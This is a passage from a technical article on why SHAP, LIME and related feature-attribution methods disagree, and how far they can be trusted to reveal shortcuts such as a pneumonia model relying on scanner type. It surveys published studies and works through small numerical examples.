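Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their ring example specially, so it doesn't show how often trained models behave this way. Contributions can also cancel without impossible combinations of feature values. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that a feature may raise the expected output when some features are known and lower it when others are, so an influential feature can score near zero for a particular case. A developer can also build a model to hide its use of a feature from these methods.

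### Shuffling each column before computing SHAP

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by looking at SHAP values beyond the real data. They define the extended support as every combination of feature values in which each value occurs somewhere in the data. In the example above, it is all six cells of the table. They proved that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere on it.

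To apply this idea, a designer shuffles each column independently, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the associations between columns. The designer then runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled rows, using the shuffled data as the background, and averages the absolute scores. In the hospital example, an eighth of the shuffled patients have scanner 1 and hospital B, and the scanner's SHAP value for them is 0.2. Another eighth have scanner 2 and hospital B, and the value for them is −0.2. The scanner's aggregate value therefore rises from 0 to 0.05.

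Scores in practice are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a result for small ones. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the aggregate SHAP value of one feature is at most ε when the features are independent. Then there is a function that doesn't use this feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than

d²ε

A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a limited sample. This result holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

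This bound is very loose. A constant can match any model with outputs between 0 and 1 to within a mean squared difference of 0.25, so with 30 features the bound adds nothing unless ε is below about 0.0003. It also applies only to an average over shuffled examples, so the difference may be larger on real examples if they include combinations of feature values that shuffling makes rare.

Shuffling can also have the opposite drawback of giving a nonzero score to a feature that affects the output only for combinations of values that never occur in the data. A designer might then keep the feature unnecessarily when pruning, but has reason to be cautious about clearing it if it is suspect, because patients at the next hospital may have those combinations.

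The guarantee is only that another function could imitate the existing model's output without the feature. A model retrained without the feature may be less accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods for eliminating features, and that they aimed to give a common practice a stronger justification.

### Can SHAP rank irrelevant features above relevant ones?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the problem can occur even without unusual data or poor approximations. They calculate exact Shapley values for small classifiers and assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, so the data has no gaps.

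They define relevance for one prediction at a time. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their current values, and keep only the minimal sets, which lose that guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

One of their classifiers works like an alarm with three sensors and a master switch. It outputs 1 if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the switch and all three sensors are on, so the output is 0. The switch is irrelevant to this prediction, because the output would be 0 with the switch off too. The three sensors are relevant, because turning off any one would change the output to 1.

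To find the switch's Shapley value, we compare the expected output before and after learning that the switch is on:

| Sensors already known to be on | Switch unknown | Switch known to be on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in the order, so its score is the average of the four differences, about 0.17. All four scores must add up to the output minus the average output, which is 0 − 0.1875 = −0.1875. The three sensors' scores therefore total about −0.36, or −0.12 each, so the irrelevant switch has the largest score in absolute terms.

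A relevant feature can also score zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example with two binary features in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. When both features are 1, the output can change only if the first feature changes, but the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.25. They trace the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula, and propose a new value function based on their definition of relevance.

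In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva looked for such cases in two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible inputs (19.7%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (16.9%) for the second. These counts include reversals of any size. The researchers also report two inputs to the first tree for which a relevant feature scored exactly zero.

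One objection is that the two sides define relevance differently. Huang and Marques-Silva test whether a feature is needed to guarantee one prediction, while a SHAP value is an average change in the output as features become known. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) notes that Shapley values cannot summarize the minimal feature sets that guarantee a prediction, because they also take account of other sets. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) adds that deciding whether a feature is relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. A score that always matched their definition would therefore generally be too slow to compute.

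Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people will still be misled if a feature with no bearing on a prediction gets the highest score. They also proved that irrelevant features never appear in the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction. This is a good reason not to use SHAP values to decide which features would have to change to alter a prediction.

The critique matters less when searching for shortcuts, because the designer wants to know whether the model uses a feature for any patient, not just a particular one. The alarm's switch is irrelevant when all the sensors are on, but the classifier uses it in other cases. In the two-feature example, the first feature scores 0 for two of the four possible inputs and 0.5 or −0.5 for the others, so its aggregate value is 0.25. This value can't be zero because, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem, a feature that affects the output must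 have a nonzero score somewhere when every combination occurs in the data. A zero for one patient is therefore much weaker evidence that the model ignores a feature than a zero across all combinations.

### Refitting the model without the feature

Another way to measure importance is to remove a feature, fit the model again and see how much worse the predictions become. This is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for feature j as

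LOCO(j) = E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²]

Here μ(X) is the average outcome given all the features, μ₋ⱼ(X) is the average outcome given all of them except feature j, and E is the average over the data. LOCO equals the increase in mean squared error from leaving out feature j.

LOCO measures what information a feature adds to the others, whereas an aggregate SHAP value describes how an existing model uses the feature. *MinShap* (2026) similarly distinguishes a feature's contribution to a prediction from its redundancy given the other features.

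Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with a Shapley importance based on prediction error, which averages a feature's LOCO over models with different sets of features. It is not the same as the aggregate SHAP value, but it shows how correlation affects methods that share credit among features. In the pneumonia data, we can vary how often opacity and scanner type match while keeping pneumonia rates at 90% for portable scans and 10% for fixed ones:

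| Patients whose opacity and scanner match | Scanner's LOCO | Scanner's error-based Shapley value | Opacity's error-based Shapley value | Scanner's aggregate SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the scanner's LOCO is zero because opacity can replace the scanner perfectly. The existing model still uses only the scanner, as its aggregate SHAP value shows. The error-based Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two features, although the model ignores opacity.

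Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, found the same kind of misplaced credit in a simulation. The outcome depended on only one of two correlated features (correlation 0.6). SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's predictive performance among its features, also assigned importance to the other feature.

The aggregate SHAP value stays at 0.40 in the table only because the model's formula doesn't change. Correlation can change the formula a model learns. If the data contained ten identical copies of the scanner column, training might spread the weight evenly, giving each copy a coefficient of 0.08 instead of giving one copy 0.8. Each copy would then have an aggregate SHAP value of 0.04 and a LOCO value of zero. A designer who pruned every feature below 0.05 would delete all ten, and one checking a repair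 might wrongly conclude that the scanner hardly mattered.

Designers can reduce this problem by scoring correlated features as a group. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, adding the others in order of correlation, and recalculating LOCO each time. A designer can also add up the ten copies' SHAP scores for each patient before taking absolute values, which gives 0.40 again.

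Verdinelli and Wasserman also recommend dividing LOCO by the variance in the feature that the other features can't predict. For the scanner, this gives 0.64, the square of its coefficient of 0.8, in the first three rows of the table, and zero divided by zero in the last row. Verdinelli and Wasserman considered measures that remove the effect of correlation by treating the features as independent, but these need predictions for combinations of features with little or no data. Such predictions are unreliable estimates of what happens to real patients. This matters less when a designer shuffles the columns to test a finished model, because the aim is only to find out what the model outputs.

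Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that whether the effect of correlation is a distortion depends on the purpose. A house's floor area and number of rooms give overlapping information about its price, so someone looking for unique information may want to give each less credit. A LOCO near zero is therefore useful evidence for pruning a single feature, since the others can make up for its loss. It is not evidence that a repaired model has stopped using the scanner, because LOCO is also zero when the model relies on the scanner and another feature is a perfect proxy for it.

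## Why do SHAP and LIME disagree, and how often?

SHAP and LIME disagree often, mostly because they measure different things about the same model. They can also differ in their reference data, how they fill in missing features, how far they vary the inputs from the original case, and what they treat as one feature. Sampling noise adds to these differences. Differences in the size of a score seldom matter to a designer, but differences in how features are ranked can, because few designers investigate more than the top-ranked features.

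### A local slope or a share of the difference

LIME measures a local change and SHAP measures a difference from the average, which is why the scanner's scores were 0.80 and 0.40. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a patient's risk for every year of age, and the average patient is 50. For a 50-year-old, SHAP gives age a score of 0 because this patient's age doesn't move the output away from the average. With LIME's binning of numerical columns switched off, LIME gives age the same slope for this patient as for everyone else.

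This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a hospital uses portable scanners for 90% of its patients, and 10% of its patients have a fever. A model there adds 0.3 to its output for a portable scan and 0.2 for a fever. A patient with both gets these scores:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 0.30 | 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1) |
| Fever | 0.20 | 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) |

For this patient, LIME ranks the scanner first, but SHAP gives fever six times as much weight as the scanner because a portable scan hardly distinguishes the patient from the others. Both methods describe the model correctly. Over all patients, the aggregate SHAP values are 0.054 for the scanner and 0.036 for fever, so a designer looking at those values would again see the scanner ranked first.

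SHAP and LIME can also disagree because the model is nonlinear. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear formula to the model around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. The paper also proves that if a formula fits a nonlinear model well on one set of altered inputs, it will fit badly on some other set. So no method can be the most accurate everywhere, and a designer has to decide which changes to the input matter.

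### Reference data

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how strongly SHAP scores depend on the background data, using a model that adds up its four features. If the background is a row of zeros, each feature's score equals its value. If the background is 100 random points between 0 and 10, each feature averages about 5, so a feature with a value of 3 scores about −2 instead of 3. Zeros give the more natural answer here, but we can tell only because we know how the model works.

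Integrated Gradients is similarly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching from a baseline of zeros to one of average values reversed the sign of most features' attributions.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and rankings became more stable as the background dataset grew. It covered only one dataset and one neural network, but its advice to use as many background examples as compute allows seems safe. LIME usually takes its reference values from the whole training set, so a designer who gives SHAP a small background is comparing two methods that use different reference data.

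### Filling in missing features

Two versions of SHAP can disagree with each other even when they use the same data. Interventional SHAP ignores the known features when it fills in the missing ones, whereas conditional SHAP takes them into account. In the pneumonia model, which outputs 0.1 + 0.8p and ignores opacity, this changes one entry of the value function for a patient with lung opacity and a portable scan:

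| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opacity | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Scanner | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Among patients with opacity, 80% have portable scans. Knowing only that this patient has opacity, we would therefore expect an output of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The conditional scores are:

- opacity: ½ × (0.74 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.12
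- scanner: ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.28

Interventional SHAP gives the scanner a score of 0.40 and gives 0 to the other feature, which the model never uses. Conditional SHAP gives the same total but shifts 0.12 from the scanner to the unused feature.

For a patient with clear lungs and a portable scan, the expected output given only that the lungs are clear is 0.26. Opacity scores −0.12 and the scanner 0.52. Conditional SHAP therefore gives the shortcut its highest scores for patients in whom the usual association between opacity and scanner type doesn't hold. If the two matched in every patient, each would score 0.20 for a patient with an opacity and a portable scan, and a designer could not tell from the scores which one the model used.

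### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional SHAP. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the model's inputs. In the hospital, severe illness leads to both opacity and a portable scan. In the model, opacity and scanner type are separate inputs, and we can change one without changing the other. To learn how an input affects the output, we should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, as interventional SHAP does.

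Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues say the interventional version is the right one, and that replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional version is a mistake. Their main evidence is an example like the one above, in which a feature that the model ignores gets a nonzero score. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) draws the same conclusion from a case in which the ignored feature only sometimes matches the one the model uses, as with opacity and scanner type.

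The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on feature combinations that never occur in reality, where the model's outputs may be meaningless. For example, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the network's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME and SHAP both calculate their scores from outputs like these.

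The error tends to grow with the share of the image that is black. KernelSHAP gives almost fully masked images more weight than LIME does, so the error could distort the two methods' scores by different amounts. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the distortion by fitting a linear correction to the network's outputs, without retraining the network.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP is true to the model because it gives scores only to features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. When the researchers trained a linear model to predict deaths without body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave body mass index a score because it correlates with features the model used.

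They tested each version on a task that should suit it. The first was to lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed because, in a linear model like theirs, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its interventional score.

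The second task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But interventional SHAP did about as well when used with an elastic net, a type of regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the main step of conditional SHAP.

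Interventional SHAP is the better choice when searching for shortcuts, because the designer wants to know what the model uses. From opacity's conditional score of 0.12, a designer could conclude that the pneumonia model uses some information about the lungs, when it uses none. The objection about unrealistic inputs is also weaker here. A patient with clear lungs and a portable scan is unusual at the first hospital but may be common at the next one, and the designer needs to know what the model would output for that patient. The objection still applies to combinations that can't occur anywhere, such as the scanner and hospital pairs in the previous section that gave a score of zero to a feature the model used.

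Conditional SHAP can score a feature that the designer has already deleted, and a high score means that the remaining inputs carry information about it. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, but add that a correlation analysis can also find proxies for that feature.

### Kernel width and sampling noise

SHAP has no equivalent of LIME's kernel width. *s-LIME* (2022) shows that three kernel widths can give clearly different explanations of the same prediction, made by a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, every feature scored zero.

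The zeros come from the kernel's formula. LIME codes each feature as 1 or 0, so any variant that differs from the original is at least 1 away from it. At a width of 0.1, such a variant's weight is at most exp(−1/0.1²), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Only variants with the same code as the original still count, and they don't show what happens when a feature changes. Ridge regression then shrinks every coefficient to zero, so even the scanner in the pneumonia model would score 0 instead of 0.80.

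LIME's scores can also change between runs, because each run draws new random variants. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features and divided it into six regions. Within each region, the label depended on three of the features. They trained a random forest, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the three highest-ranked features each time.

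The features LIME selected varied between runs. In some regions, LIME mostly picked the features that defined the region instead of those that determined the label there. When Zhang and colleagues drew the variants for one point in these regions from a range one-tenth as wide, LIME found the right features. On a model that predicted reoffending, however, LIME selected nearly the same features in every run.

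*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the November 2026 census study, measured this noise. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs on the same person was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. However, each KernelSHAP explanation used 60,000 altered inputs (1,500 sets of features, each with 40 background rows) and each LIME explanation used 5,000, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of computation. TreeSHAP computes exact scores, so it has no noise of this kind.

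### What counts as one feature

Two explanations can also disagree because they divide the same information into different units. If a designer turns each occupation in the census data into its own yes/no column, as many models require, occupation gets 15 scores. Each may be small even if occupation as a whole matters a lot. A column for scanner type could likewise drop down a ranking if it were split into many types.

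Merging categories can also hide a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the SHAP importance of race to nearly zero. According to the paper, a vendor could use such choices to hide a model's use of a protected feature, with little effect on the predictions and without retraining the model.

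The November 2026 study tested a milder change. The researcher trained a random forest to predict income, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the unchanged model. The study tested six versions, using three, five or ten ranges that either had equal widths or held equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise in all six versions, with a typical change of 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's score changed by more than its noise in only two, both with three ranges.

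Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. SHAP values must add up to the output minus the average output, so they have to change when the output does. LIME can absorb the change in its formula's intercept. The rankings hardly changed with either method. The median correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. But the study changed only one column and, unlike the earlier paper, did not merge categories.

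### How often do the methods disagree in practice?

The most detailed evidence comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

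The data scientists didn't expect the scores themselves to match. All but one said that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features (21 people), gave them the same sign (19) and put them in the same order (18), and 16 also compared particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, where lower values mean more disagreement. The last column of the table shows how well LIME and KernelSHAP agreed when they scored the same patches of photographs:

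| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP on image patches |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that are on both lists | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are on both lists in the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
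| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.93 |

If one method's top three features are scanner, age and fever, and another's are age, scanner and cough, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

The researchers compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

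The tabular data covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. For the defendants, explanations of a neural network had fairly high feature agreement for the top five features, but this is weak evidence of agreement because any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three. Rank agreement was lower, and it fell as the lists got longer. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because there were more features to rank.

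Plain gradients always agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input always agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the input, while the second also accounts for how far each feature is from a baseline. We would expect this pattern if most disagreement comes from methods measuring different things.

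Disagreement was worst for text. The researchers compared explanations of a network that sorted news sentences by topic. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Across all the words, LIME's ranking had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of the other methods, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

The close match on image patches is the exception, and the causes described above may explain it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) points out that LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight the altered inputs. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues gave both methods the same patches, which have no ranges or categories to code, so little besides the weighting could differ. The gradient methods, which score single pixels, did not agree in the same way. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

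### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) which explanation they would rely on. About half came from universities and half from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions about defendants. For each pair, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

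Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or a newer paper behind it, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. In 23%, the reason was that LIME or SHAP was more suitable for tabular data.

Fourteen participants said they had also met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used some measure of how faithful an explanation was to the model. The paper's statement that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 people. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that practitioners had an agreed procedure.

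Relying on intuition is particularly risky when looking for shortcuts. If one explanation of a pneumonia prediction highlights the lungs and the other highlights the scanner, the first looks more sensible. A designer who chooses it on that basis discards the explanation that would have revealed the shortcut.

### What disagreement does to a search

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found the same kind of disagreement in a current credit-risk model. They trained the model, which combines four tree ensembles with a neural network, on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ranked the model's 17 input columns with SHAP on 100 applications and with LIME on 50.

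The two top-ten lists had eight columns in common, but two random lists of ten out of 17 would share about six. The two methods ranked the eight shared columns in only loosely related orders. The Kendall correlation was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones, and it was not statistically significant. The two top-three lists had only one column in common.

LIME's top column, which recorded whether the applicant owned their home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. If that column had been a shortcut, a designer who checked only SHAP's top ten would have missed it. Pratama and Tseng did not establish why the rankings differed. Using different applications may have contributed. If few applicants owned their homes outright, SHAP's averaging may also have hidden a large effect, as it did with the rare portable scans.

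Averaging the two lists doesn't solve the problem. Pratama and Tseng rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, but concluded that the resulting order was not a consensus of the two. For the patient with a fever and a portable scan, the scanner's rescaled score is 1 under LIME and 0 under SHAP, while the fever's is 0 under LIME and 1 under SHAP. Both features average 0.5, so the average doesn't help the designer judge either one.

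Designers who want to miss fewer shortcuts can investigate every feature near the top of either list. This takes more time and produces more false alarms, but a direct test of the model can later rule out the harmless features. Even features near the top of both lists need that test, because a suppressor, for example, can be at the top of both without being a shortcut.

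## How can a designer settle whether the model relies on the feature?

The most reliable way is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. Attributions can suggest which feature to change, but SHAP and LIME can both highlight a harmless feature, and they can disagree only because their settings differ. When they disagree, it makes sense to check the settings first, since this takes little time and may remove the disagreement.

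### Matching the settings

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement. The designer checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compares their value functions and reference data, and measures each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

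| What to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Output | SHAP explains the log-odds and LIME explains the probability |
| Feature units | SHAP scores each occupation separately and LIME scores occupation as a whole |
| Reference data | SHAP uses 100 background patients and LIME uses the whole training set |
| Value function | One SHAP explanation is interventional and the other is conditional |
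| Sampling error | Two features swap places when LIME runs again with a new random seed |

Both methods should also explain the same cases.

In the pneumonia model, the scanner scored 0.40 with SHAP and 0.80 with LIME. That difference disappears if the designer gives SHAP a single background patient with clear lungs and a fixed scan. The output with no known features is then 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the scanner's SHAP value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

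### What disagreement remains

SHAP and LIME can disagree about features that act together, even with matching settings. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in missing features and how it treats interactions, in which one feature's effect depends on another.

Suppose a model adds 0.3 to a patient's predicted risk if the scan came from a portable scanner. It adds 0.4 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, but nothing for either symptom alone. The patient has all three features and the reference patient has none. SHAP gives the scanner 0.3 and splits the 0.4 equally between the symptoms, so each scores 0.2. With a fairly narrow kernel, LIME relies mostly on variants in which only one feature has changed. Removing either symptom lowers the risk by the full 0.4, so each symptom scores close to 0.4 and the scanner close to 0.3. SHAP therefore ranks the scanner first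 and LIME ranks it last, although both sets of scores are computed correctly.

Krishna and colleagues found that explanations of a neural network disagreed with one another at least as much as those of a logistic regression, and interactions between features may be one reason. They suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model.

Retraining can change a ranking too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others. If opacity and scanner type matched in every patient, one training run might produce a model that used scanner type and the next a model that used opacity. A ranking that described each model correctly would then change between runs. To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over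 many models. The average describes the data, but a designer about to release one model needs to know which feature that model uses.

### Picking a favourite method

Many practitioners settle a disagreement between methods by trusting the one they like best. A more careful designer might choose the method with the best score for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. That choice can depend on the measure used, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these can rank the same two explanations differently. When they do, the designer needs a reason to prefer one measure over another.

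A designer also can't safely rely on a method's record on other data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME on groups of similarly accurate models. Both had a violation rate of 6% on housing data, but on wine data the rate was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME, so the dataset affected the rate more than the method did.

Designers can at least rule out some attribution methods by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. If the attributions hardly change, they don't describe what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation among the methods that fail this check, which may help explain its high false-alarm values in the experiments with planted tags. They add that a method can pass the check and still be uninformative.

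### Keeping only the features on which methods agree

A designer can also investigate only the features that several methods rank highly. This saves time but can discard the shortcut. It would have excluded LIME's top feature in Pratama and Tseng's credit-risk model, for example.

Agreement between methods also proves little when they share an error. Haufe and colleagues point out that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance can all give importance to a suppressor. When all four do so, their agreement is no better evidence of a shortcut than the result from one method.

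*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared agreement between methods with measured effects. The researchers used a tool to convert GPT-2's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and trained a small neural network to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then ranked 116 of the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The three rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another.

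The researchers then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The attribution scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these shifts and did not reliably predict their direction. But the scores explained the small network's output, while the interventions changed GPT-2's output. This difference probably accounts for some of the poor prediction, so the experiment is weaker evidence against attributions than the low correlations suggest. It still shows that three methods can agree with each other without predicting the effect a designer cares about.

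Agreement between methods is more useful when they make different mistakes. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 shortcut detectors on artificial embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. On data with no shortcut, three detectors raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed all the false alarms, but that rule would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detectors flagged.

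Unreliable detectors can also inflate the number that flag a feature. When Cajas and colleagues tested real chest X-rays from one collection, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex. After they excluded the three that always raised an alarm, only three to five of ten did. These detectors test the embeddings for information about sex, which a model can contain without using it for a diagnosis.

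In a search for shortcuts, disagreement between explanation methods is a better reason to examine a feature than to drop it. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in an interface that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side, along with if-then rules extracted from the model, so that experts can compare contradictions with what they know. The three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but nobody measured how many shortcuts it helped them find.

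### Training the model so that explanations agree

A designer can also change the model until the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · disagreement loss

The disagreement loss falls as the scores from two methods correlate more strongly. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much agreement matters compared with accuracy. The training used plain gradients and Integrated Gradients because the training algorithm must be able to differentiate the methods.

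On housing data with λ = 0.5, these two methods put 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the networks might have achieved this by making every explanation meaningless. To check, they added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often LIME ranked at least one of them among its top five features. On the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. It would have happened in over 98% of cases if LIME had ranked features at random, so the explanations still separated useful columns from useless ones.

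But a scanner column helps predict the training labels, so this check would not catch it. SHAP and LIME already rank the pneumonia model's two features the same way, even though the model is bad. Training for agreement also produces a new model, so its explanations can't show what the old model relied on.

### What a SHAP value cannot establish

Mathematics also limits what a designer can infer from a SHAP value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, considers someone who uses attributions to choose between two claims about a model, for example that changing a feature slightly would or would not change the output. The main theorem has three conditions:

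- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus a reference output, and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both.
- The possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The claims concern the model's behaviour near one case, and the feature is continuous or has more than a few possible values.

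Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the claims from the attributions satisfies

worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Someone who ignored the model and guessed "effect" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. In the worst case, the attributions' sensitivity and specificity also add up to 1, so they are no better than random guessing.

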